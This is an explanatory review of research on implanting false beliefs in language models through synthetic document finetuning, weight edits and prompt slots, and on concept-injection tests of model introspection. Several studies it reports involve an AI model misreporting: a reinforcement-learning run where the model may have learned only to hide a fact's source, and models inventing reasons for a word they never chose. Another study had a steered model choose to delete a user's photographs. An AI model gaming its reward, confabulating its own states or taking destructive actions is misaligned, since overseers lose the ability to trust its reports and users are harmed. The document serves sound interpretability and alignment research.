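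Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) deals with consequences by including them in the training text. The experimenter trains the model on thousands of documents that all presuppose the chosen fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, adapted a procedure that Rowan Wang and colleagues had published earlier that year:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, with supporting background and implications. For a false law of gravity, the description can settle whether a year is still the same length.
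2. Have a language model list types of documents that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, then propose individual documents, write them and revise them.
3. Put the same short label at the start of every document, and mix the 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Do not train the model to predict the label.
4. Train a chat model to predict this text, adjusting a small set of added weights.

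The third step keeps the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, and generating them with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 cost about $80 per fact. Training on these varied documents worked about as well for direct questions as training on paraphrases of the original description, but it led the model to use the fact much more in indirect ones.

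Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with prompting, using 24 false facts in four classes. Except where noted, they implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Class | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect | None, because the events came after its training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a particular event |
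| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Contradicts technical knowledge, but sounds plausible |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |

### How deep the beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues defined belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They measured it by how widely the model applies the fact, how well the fact survives scrutiny, and how closely its internal representation resembles that of a true statement. The first two measures extend the standards of use and coherence from the Sydney example.

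One egregious false fact was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. To see how widely a model applied it, the researchers asked the model for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. To test how the belief held up under scrutiny, they had the model criticise a text that contained the false fact, or defend its view over four turns against Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for the truth. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

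To test prompting, Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and used the best one. The prompted models did well on the first measure, applying the false facts in coding tasks and rough estimates, but badly on the second, often abandoning the facts when challenged.

AlphaEdit did poorly on both. It often planted one detail of a story and left the rest unchanged, and adding more rewordings did not reliably help. The method reads its key from the activation at the subject's last token, which also contains information about everything earlier in the sentence. In a long sentence, the edit therefore attaches the new value to a mixture of the subject and its context. AlphaEdit was designed for single associations, so stories of several paragraphs are a hard test for it, but few beliefs consist of a single association.

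SDF did well on both, except with egregious facts. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A fact's prior plausibility, measured by the probability the untrained model gave the false answer over the true one, explained about 60% of the variation in most of the scores.

Extra reasoning did not usually dislodge the implanted facts either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, question its own knowledge in up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It changed its position in at most 10% of cases. This evidence is limited, because training for reasoning may never have taught models to question their factual beliefs.

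Outside evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the SDF models' belief in the false version fell substantially. A search result supporting the false version moved models without SDF training away from the truth by a similar amount, so in this respect the implanted facts behaved much like ordinary knowledge. By contrast, in two small models, Li and colleagues' planted coin-toss predictions faded faster than predictions based on real records.

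One result from Slocum and colleagues is harder to reconcile with how people form beliefs. They put a notice at the top of every training document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, but the models still came to believe the facts, except for the egregious ones. When asked directly, the models could tell that documents with such notices were untrustworthy. Either they did not use this ability during training, or it had little effect on what they learned.

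### Telling the model that it was taught something false

One of the scrutiny tests also tests self-report. The researchers told the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false, and instructed it to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". If the model had kept its old belief and could report it, this instruction gave it a strong reason to do so.

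In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In the implanted story, it passed by 52% to 48%. Under the instruction, the SDF model still reported that the amendment had passed and gave the false margin. The prompted model said that voters had defeated it. The model edited with AlphaEdit denied that any finetuning had affected it, then also gave the true result. Across all the facts, the instruction lowered belief only slightly in SDF models and substantially in prompted ones.

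Slocum and colleagues tested whether the SDF model was only pretending by comparing it with another model that they told to pretend the false story was true. The pretending model gave the false answer to ordinary questions, but did much worse at this when told to examine its own reasoning. This suggests that SDF does more than teach a model to pretend. It does not show that the old belief is gone, because the SDF model might still have it and be unable to tell which of its two answers came from the finetuning.

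The researchers also asked models what false information they had recently learned. Models trained without the label and the extra web pages sometimes named the implanted fact, but they named it about as often when asked what *true* information they had learned. Their answers therefore seem to reflect how prominent the topic had become rather than a judgment that the fact was false. Models trained with the label and the web pages could almost never name the fact.

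Asking the models about surprising beliefs worked better and often brought out the implanted fact. The synthetic documents used words such as "unexpected" much more often than ordinary web text did, so these models may only have learned to associate the fact with surprise. An experimenter who saw only the question and the correct answer could easily mistake that association for self-knowledge.

### What truth probes can and cannot settle

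Slocum and colleagues first measured belief internally with ordinary truth probes. They trained each probe on activations from 200 statements that correctly or incorrectly categorized companies, plants and other things, then applied it to the implanted facts. In both prompted and SDF models, the probes usually classified the false version as true and the real one as false, except when the implanted fact was egregious. Prompted models passed this test but gave up the facts when challenged, so passing it is not enough to establish a belief.

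They then used what they call adversarial probes to look for any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and added 20 topics on which they had not trained it. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. If some direction separates true from false statements on other topics and also marks implanted falsehoods as false, such a probe should find it.

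The probes identified most of the false facts, including those implanted with SDF, but they missed all the SDF facts about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. At the layer tested, no linear probe of this kind could tell the facts they missed from genuine knowledge.

The probes' detection of some false facts doesn't show that the model disbelieves them, because a probe can use any difference that correlates with falsity in its training data, and SDF leaves several. Slocum and colleagues controlled for this by including true facts implanted with the same kind of synthetic document. When they left those out, the probes caught more of the false facts about earlier events, so training does leave a trace that is separate from truth.

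Even with this control, the probe seemed to respond to more than truth. Slocum and colleagues broke one probe's direction down into more interpretable features. Some features responded to false statements and others to hypothetical scenarios, which could mean that the model treats the implanted facts as suppositions. Others responded to normality or convention, and the researchers suspect that these picked up the surprised tone of the synthetic documents. A model could represent a claim as surprising and still take it to be true, as people often do.

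### One model for many false facts

SDF requires a new training run for each fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to replace these runs with a single model that believes any fact placed in a marked slot in its system prompt.

They generated about 10,000 false facts and, for each one, several hundred documents that assumed it was true. They put a fact in the slot, followed by one of its documents, and trained the model to predict only the document. They also included true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the slot as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary questions with the slot empty or holding an irrelevant fact, so that the model would otherwise behave normally. Then they tested the model with facts it had never seen.

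The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the fact without the model mentioning the slot or the prompt, even in its reasoning. For simple questions, it was 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which made the test easier. On facts from two public datasets, the rate also rose with the number of training facts, but only from about 0.16 at 100 facts to 0.6 at 4,000. When challenged repeatedly, the model abandoned its facts more often than models trained with SDF on one fact each. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of answers followed the fact, but at most 20% did so without citing the prompt, so that model seems to have learned mainly to follow whatever is in the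 slot.

To stop the model from citing the fact's source, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for acting on the fact without mentioning where it came from. This raised the belief rate, on some tests to the level of ordinary SDF. But the reward was nearly the same as the measure, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model might only have learned not to mention the slot. In one failed run, the belief rate reached a perfect 1.0 while the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

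### Looking for signs of falsity inside

Because of this problem, Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the model with a Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026. It estimates which words an activation in a middle layer is pushing the model towards, whether or not the model ends up writing them. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix J that approximates how small changes in that layer's activation h change the final layer's activation. They then compute Jh and convert the result into words the same way the model converts its final activation.

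Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives this count at the end of the slot, averaged over layers 16 to 28.

| Model | Fact in the slot | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
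| SDF on one fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the slot | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the slot | False | 0.013 |

On this measure, the slot-trained model handled false facts like true ones. Lenses fitted separately to each trained model gave similar results, which is evidence against the possibility that training had changed the activations so much that the original lens no longer worked on them.

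Training may still have weakened the model's signs of doubt without creating a belief. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt outside the slot, the lens's falsity count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Before reinforcement learning, a fact's falsity count also had almost no correlation with how often the slot-trained model kept to that fact under challenge. Afterwards, the correlation was moderate and in the expected direction.

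Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believes the facts they implanted about its own situation, such as whether it is working for a real company or taking part in a test. For these facts, they measured only behaviour, which cannot show whether the model believes them or is just going along with them. But many self-report tests would need to implant facts of this kind.

### What the experimenter knows in each case

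SDF produces the most belief-like states of the methods here, but the experimenter knows only what the documents contained and has to infer the model's resulting state from behaviour and probes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that checking whether SDF worked takes essentially the same methods as checking whether an ordinary model has a belief.

SDF can also change more than the chosen fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, while models trained with SDF on a single false fact gave it an average of 0.343. Training on confident accounts of things that never happened seems to have made these models more likely to judge other invented things real.

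Training a model on a fact creates a problem for self-reports called causal bypassing. A model trained on 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F may say it believes 450°F is the right temperature only because it learned that sentence. It is more informative to ask for reports that the documents never contained, such as how sure the model is or whether the oven temperature influenced its estimate of a bakery's costs.

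Weight edits also leave a recognisable mark. ROME adds a matrix with an unusually simple structure, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to identify the edited layer and the type of fact from the changed weights.

| Method | What is known about the planted state | How long it lasts | How natural it is | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation edit | The exact change to the activations, but not whether it works as a belief | While someone applies it, with effects that can fade as the model reads on | Varies with the method and strength; strong edits can be far outside the normal range | Some example prompts and access to the activations |
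| Weight edit | The exact change to the weights and the association it targets, but not how far the consequences follow | In every conversation, though thousands of later edits can degrade it | Often inconsistent with related facts, and detectable in the weights | One calculation per fact, without retraining the whole model |
| SDF | The training documents, but not the state they produced | In every conversation, though strong contrary evidence weakens it | Close to genuine knowledge for plausible facts, and distinguishable for most others | About 40,000 documents, or $80, plus a training run for each fact; the slot method shares one run among many facts |
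| Prompting | The text the model read, but not whether it accepted it | While the text is in the prompt | Comes from ordinary reading, but often gives way when challenged | Almost nothing |

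## Can models notice that something has been injected, and say what it is?

With concept injection, unlike SDF, experimenters know exactly what they added to the model. But the method plants a concept rather than a belief, so it can test self-report only in a basic way, by checking whether the model notices the addition and whether it can name the concept.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria.

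| Criterion | What the description must do | A description that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Match the state | A model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding | Depend causally on the state | A model correctly calls itself a transformer because its training text did |
| Internality | Depend on the state through activations, not through text the model has already written | A model infers that someone has tricked it into breaking its rules because its last few replies look odd |
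| Metacognitive representation | Come from an internal record of being in the state, not from the state alone | A model steered towards "love" begins "I am thinking about" and ends with "love" |

Injecting a known concept tests accuracy and grounding directly, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. If a model reports an injection only when there has been one, it must have detected something about its own state, though perhaps only that something is unusual.

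### The injected-thoughts experiment

Lindsey's 50 words included dust, origami, xylophones and denim. He made each vector by subtraction, as described earlier, using 100 other words as the baseline. He tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, along with unreleased "helpful-only" variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests.

In the prompt, an interpretability researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. He then asks whether the model detects such a thought and, if it does, what the thought is about. Lindsey started adding the vector at the line break before this question and continued until the end of the model's reply. He tried many layers and four strengths, with 50 trials for each combination.

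Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To succeed, the tested model had to reply coherently, say it had noticed an injected thought, and name the right concept. It could not name the concept before saying it had noticed the thought. In one failed trial, with the vector for amphitheaters injected into a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, compared its mental state to "my typical amphitheaters", and only then said this was odd.

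The grading was lenient in one respect. Lindsey instructed the grader to count "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the word as a success, but a model that had only become more likely to mention the word could write that too.

### Success in about one trial in five

Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought.

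The 20% figure comes from about ten successes in 50 trials. It may be a little high, because Lindsey picked the best settings after seeing the results. But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between ten in 50 and zero in 100.

Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors less often than concept vectors. Lindsey had to make them as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model reported any, and it then reported only 9 in 100. The model detected concept vectors with their signs reversed, at strength 4, about as well as ordinary ones. In both cases, the words it claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Nobody knows what these vectors mean to the model, so the words can't be checked, but Lindsey suspects that the model made them up. If so, a model can notice an injection without knowing its content.

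Opus 4.1 did best when the injected concept was an abstract noun, such as justice or betrayal, but it also had some success with famous people, countries, objects and verbs.

The prompt also affected the results. In one variant, Lindsey invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming a detection. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

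Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, fairly often claimed to notice an injection when there was none. None of them gave more correct reports than false alarms. Some helpful-only variants also gave many false alarms, and the Opus 4 variant most often claimed to notice an apple or an elephant.

Opus 4 and 4.1 clearly did best, but performance among the other models had little relation to their general capability.

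### How the reports fail

At low injection strengths, Opus 4.1 usually reported detecting nothing. The signal may simply have been too weak, though some concepts went undetected at strengths that were enough for others. Sometimes the injected concept appeared in the denial. With the vector for oceans, the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed".

At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the model's responses. With the vector for dust, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and with the vector for vegetables, it said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Even stronger injections often produced garbled text.

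Even successful reports contained details that nobody could verify. When Opus 4.1 identified the injected concept as constellations, its report also described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in its processing. Lindsey treats only the detection and the concept's name as confirmed.

He told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode" because they asked Claude to do something it had never encountered in training. Models may therefore report their ordinary states more reliably than the 20% suggests. The experiment may also be measuring a reaction to strange activations, which would reveal little about ordinary ones.

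### Telling thoughts from text

A model might report an injected concept because the injection made the word seem to be in the prompt. To test this, Lindsey added a concept vector while the model read an unrelated sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." In one run he asked the model which word it thought about as it read the line, and in another he asked it to repeat the line.

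A model passed if it gave a word related to the injected concept in the first run and copied the sentence exactly in the second. For the first run, a grader matched the model's word to one of ten candidates, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. All the Claude models scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest.

So the injection had not overwritten the text. But this result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the first experiment, because a model that had only become more likely to say "bread" would also pass. Lindsey does not find the result very surprising and presents it as proof that the ability exists, not that it is general. The Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

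### Making an accident look intended

In the second companion test, Lindsey wrote part of the model's reply for it, a technique called prefilling. He showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. The model usually said, correctly, that the word was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added the bread vector to the model's activations on the earlier sentence. Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. It sometimes claimed it had meant to say "bread" and invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding a vector for a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the bread vector after the prefilled answer.

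These reports are false, because the model never chose the word. Yet they depend on the planted state, and the claim that the model meant to say "bread" can be true or false. This makes the test closer to planting a belief than the first experiment was. But Lindsey suggests that the model may just check how well the word fits its earlier activations, rather than remember an intention.

The injection worked best slightly past the middle of the model and had no effect at the layer that was best for detecting thoughts, so Opus 4.1 probably uses different mechanisms for the two tasks.

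Lindsey's last experiment tested whether models can control their internal states rather than report them. He asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations matched the word's vector more closely than when he told them not to think about it, but even when he told them not to, the match was usually stronger than for other words. He notes that this ability may not require introspection.

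### Open models and later Claude models

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first experiment with 500 concepts in two open models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Both detected a moderate share of injections and gave no false alarms on the standard prompt. But when asked to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, Gemma also reported injections that had not happened.

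Like the base model in Lindsey's tests, the base version of Gemma could not tell whether anything had been injected. It claimed an injection in about 40% of trials either way. Macar and colleagues also tested versions of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, saved at successive stages of training. The model detected injections at a moderate rate with almost no false alarms only after a stage that trained it to prefer some answers over others, though none of its training concerned injected thoughts.

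Models' tendency to answer with denials seems to hide part of this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that controls refusals from Gemma's activations, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model noticed and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

Models can name an injected concept more easily once the reply already says they detected one. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tested Mamba-3 and Nemotron, which carry a running state from token to token. It started each reply with a statement that the model had detected a thought, then checked which word the model predicted next. Mamba-3 predicted the injected word in 49 of 101 cases, and Nemotron did in 93 of 99. Because the models didn't produce that opening statement themselves, the test doesn't show whether either would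 have noticed the injection.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tested later Claude models, using the Jacobian lens to write to activations as well as read them. The researchers told Claude that someone might have injected a thought, then added the lens's pattern for lightning to its activations, and Claude reported a thought about lightning. Anthropic reports the same result for many concepts but gives no success rate to compare with Lindsey's 20%.

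This result is less surprising given how the lens works. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the pattern for a word is the direction that, on average over a thousand prompts, most raises the chance that the model will produce that word now or later. Adding the pattern for lightning should therefore make the model more likely to mention lightning.

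In another test with the lens, Claude silently chose a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with an equally strong one for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. Replacing the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The changed answers show that such an edit can alter a value that later computation uses, which the Sydney test also requires.

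But an edit can also change a model's report without changing some of its other processing. While Claude was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its activation pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude's report accurately described the edited pattern, but not everything in the model that represented the language.

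### Judging where and how strongly

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. It at first seemed to detect injections well. With a strong injection at the first layer, its accuracy on a yes-or-no question reached 97.3%, adjusted for its usual preference for "no".

However, the same injections also made the model more likely to say yes to absurd questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The log-odds of "yes" over "no" rose by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for the absurd ones, so the apparent detection was entirely a bias toward answering yes.

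Hahami and colleagues then asked Llama questions that a bias toward saying yes could not help it answer. They injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They swapped the strengths so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. At layer 3, with strengths of 3 and 7, Llama was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better when the strengths were further apart.

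In another task, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. With injections at layer 2, Llama chose correctly in up to 88% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. It could no longer identify the sentence when the injection came after about layer 8, or judge the injection's strength after about layer 10.

Llama can therefore use information about where and how strongly an experimenter has disturbed its activations. Hahami and colleagues did not test whether it can name the injected concept, because injecting a concept vector also makes the model more likely to produce the concept's word. The injections worked only in the first few layers, where activations are still close to the words of the prompt, so Llama may have been noticing that a sentence looked strange to it.

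### A "yes" that fades before the answer

A model that denies an injection may still contain information about it. Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues looked for such information in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The first exchange of each conversation had the same text in every run, and they added a concept vector only while the model processed that exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message.

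Transformers store some intermediate results for earlier tokens and use them when processing later ones. Traces of the injection therefore remained after the vector was removed, even though the text contained no sign of it. The researchers started the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

By default, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without it and 0.3% with it. The researchers then added a document to the prompt. It argued that models can introspect, explained how later tokens draw on earlier activations, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

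To see what happened inside the model, they converted the activations at each layer into words as if that layer were the last. They had injected the concepts at layers 21 to 42 of 64. Runs with and without an injection began to differ only at about layer 48. They differed most at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%. That probability fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training may have taught the model to suppress such claims. This would fit Macar and colleagues' result with refusals.

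An earlier abstract by Kulveit and colleagues credited the improvement to "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms". The full set of prompts makes it doubtful that the information helped because it was accurate. The table shows the average of the model's accuracy with an injection and its accuracy without one, where chance is 50%.

| Model | What the prompt said about the change | No document | Document on introspection |
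|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | Correct: concepts added to activations | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen 32B | Wrong: weights finetuned towards a concept | About 52% | 84% |
| Qwen 72B | Correct | 55% | 89% |
| Llama 70B | Correct | 75% | 38% |

The document helped Qwen 32B even more when the prompt described the change wrongly, but Llama did worse with it. Qwen 32B reached 68% on a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" without any document, and 84% with a page of meaningless filler text. But Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer that question just because a concept was active, without noticing that anyone had put it there.

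To test naming, the researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the one that had been injected. The document raised the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's answer from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best combination of prompts raised it to 1.66 bits, out of a maximum of about 3.2. With that combination, the model's internal answer was almost always right when the injected concept was programming and never right when it was cats or bread.

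Given these results, a model's denial is weak evidence that it has no information about a planted state. But the results don't give a reliable way to get a model to report that information, because a prompt that helps one model can mislead another.

### Injected pain

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested whether models report a state that would matter more for their welfare. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added it to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while the models read neutral tasks and wrote their answers. He then asked them what, if anything, had changed, and offered five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing.

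Ferrara varied the strength of the injection and the wording of the question. He also compared the pain vector with random vectors that disturbed the models' output by the same amount. In his most useful control, he removed the vector and gave the model the same conversation, including the answer it had written while the vector was active. If the model named pain equally often in this condition, it could have inferred the pain from its own words, and the report would fail Lindsey's internality criterion.

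The models almost never reported pain. The two smaller models were tested in 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, including some with a version of the smaller Qwen model that had extra training against denying feelings. In 35 of these, there were no reports of pain. In the other, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials with the vector and in 3 of the same 120 without it. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials.

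Yet adding the pain direction changed the models' behaviour. Ferrara gave the larger Qwen model a choice between a button that would delete a user's photographs and one that would turn on a desk lamp. With the pain direction added, it chose deletion 80% to 83% of the time, compared with 16% to 29% with a sadness direction of the same size. Part of this effect may be a shift towards whichever option appeared first. In a related task where the other button did nothing, the model with the pain direction added chose deletion in 92% of trials when the delete button came first and in 16% when it came second.

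The information was also still present when the model began its report. A probe at that point could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Ferrara also trained small sets of added weights to report the injected states. With these weights, the model answered correctly on every pain trial in tasks not used in training, so the format of the question did not prevent a correct answer.

In the main runs, the vector was no longer active while the model wrote its report, so Ferrara also tested keeping it on throughout the question and the answer. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports, but under the same steering it also named pain in 38.3% of its judgements about the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. At that strength, the vector seems to have made Llama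 more likely to name pain whatever it was describing.

"Pain" may not have been the right answer, however. When Ferrara steered Llama with this direction and had it complete "I feel", it used words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but never words for physical pain. So a model that didn't choose "pain" from his list may have been in a different state from the one he meant to plant. This would not explain why the models so rarely reported any change. In the smaller models, the vector reliably increased such reports in only one of 108 combinations involving pain, sadness or fear. In that combination, Llama reported a change in 8 more trials out of 120, but didn't call it pain.

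Trained denial does not fully explain the models' failure to report the injection either. With the extra training against denying feelings, the smaller Qwen model still answered one version of the question with "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials, including those with no injection. But Ferrara's models are smaller or older than those that did best in other studies, and one is the Llama model whose apparent success on yes-or-no detection Hahami and colleagues traced to a bias toward answering yes. His results are therefore weak evidence about what a more capable model would report.

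## Do detection reports come from the injected state or from side effects of the edit?

When a model reports an injected thought only in runs that contain one, the injection must have caused the report, but it may have done so by a route that involves no self-knowledge. In the small Llama model that Hahami and colleagues tested, for example, the injections increased "yes" answers to absurd questions as much as they increased reports of an injected thought. Critics have proposed four such routes.

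| Rival explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias: the edit favours "yes" whatever the question | Detection questions and unrelated questions shift towards "yes" equally | Ask unrelated questions, or questions that "yes" cannot answer |
| Steered mention: the edit makes the model more likely to say the concept's word | The model names the concept less often once the edit stops | Stop the edit before the reply begins |
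| Generic anomaly detection: the model responds to something unusual but has no access to what it is | Detection without correct naming, and similar reports after strange prompts | Ask about the wrong concept, or use a strange prompt and no edit |
| Inference from text: the model sees odd words in the conversation and concludes that someone has interfered | The same words produce the same report without an edit | Insert the odd words by hand |

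More than one of these can be true of the same model.

### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts, Lindsey's 50 words and 771 other nouns, each at many layers and strengths. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model did so in control runs without an injection, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Qwen's true rate of false alarms could therefore be as high as about 10%, still far below 53.9%.

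The models named the right concept much less often. The best rate at any layer was 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama, even though the grader, another language model, had instructions to be very lenient and accept, for example, "cold" for "snow".

Percentages like these depend on what researchers count. In an invented example, a model goes through 100 trials with an injection and 100 without. With the injection, it produces garbled text in 40 trials, says no in 30 and says yes in 30, and it names the right concept in 9 of the trials where it says yes. Without the injection, it says yes twice and never produces garbled text.

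| Measure (invented numbers) | Garbled replies count as failures | Garbled replies left out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 of 100 = 30% | 30 of 60 = 50% |
| Detection with the right concept | 9 of 100 = 9% | 9 of 60 = 15% |
| False alarms | 2 of 100 = 2% | 2 of 100 = 2% |
| Detection minus false alarms | 28 points | 48 points |

Lederman and Mahowald excluded garbled replies, while *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* counted them as failures. Both choices are defensible, but the difference makes the studies' figures hard to compare. The figures also depend on how strictly the grader judges replies. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials under strict scoring, on the same Llama model that Lederman and Mahowald used.

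### Measuring yes-bias

Lindsey checked for yes-bias by counting how often an injection made the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions. But this count can miss a bias, because even a large shift towards "yes" may not change the answer if the model already gave "no" a very high probability.

Log-odds avoid this problem. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no", so they are zero when the two are equally likely and negative when "no" is more likely. The numbers in this table are also invented.

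| Question (invented numbers) | Log-odds without the edit | Log-odds with the edit | Change | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −6 | −1 | +5 | Rises from 0.2% to 27% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −9 | −4 | +5 | Rises from 0.01% to 1.8% |

The edit shifted both questions by the same amount, so the change specific to detection is 5 − 5 = 0. Counting answers would instead show frequent detection and almost no yes-bias, but only because the model started out surer that the answer to the flat-Earth question was "no". If the edit had moved the flat-Earth question only from −9 to −8, the difference would be 5 − 1 = 4, and yes-bias could explain only a fifth of the shift on the detection question.

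In a replication on 14 open models from five families, this difference averaged 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. It ranged from −2.83 in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to +4.14 in one with 1.7 billion. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Godet had found something similar in a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters, where injections shifted answers to the detection question and to questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" by similar amounts.

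The edit may make the model less sure of everything, rather than giving it a preference for "yes". In the 14 models, the answers that started as the firmest "no" moved furthest. To separate the two possibilities, the experimenter reversed the questions, asking "Is the Earth round?" and "Was this a control trial?" A preference for "yes" would strengthen the correct answer about the Earth, whereas a general loss of certainty would weaken it. Individual models gave mixed results, but over all the questions together, confident "yes" and "no" answers both moved towards zero.

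If an edit halved all log-odds, they would rise by 3 for the detection question in the example and by 4.5 for the flat-Earth question. Subtracting the second rise from the first would give −1.5, even though the edit treated both questions alike. A fair comparison needs factual questions that, before the edit, the model answers about as confidently as the detection question.

Lederman and Mahowald found less yes-bias in their two models. They asked 20 simple questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, 750 times each with an injection. Of the questions Qwen answered "no" without an injection, only the one asking whether it had a special interest in fruits got many "yes" answers with one. When they converted activations at each layer into words, injections usually made "no" more likely on these questions, which is hard to explain with a simple yes-bias.

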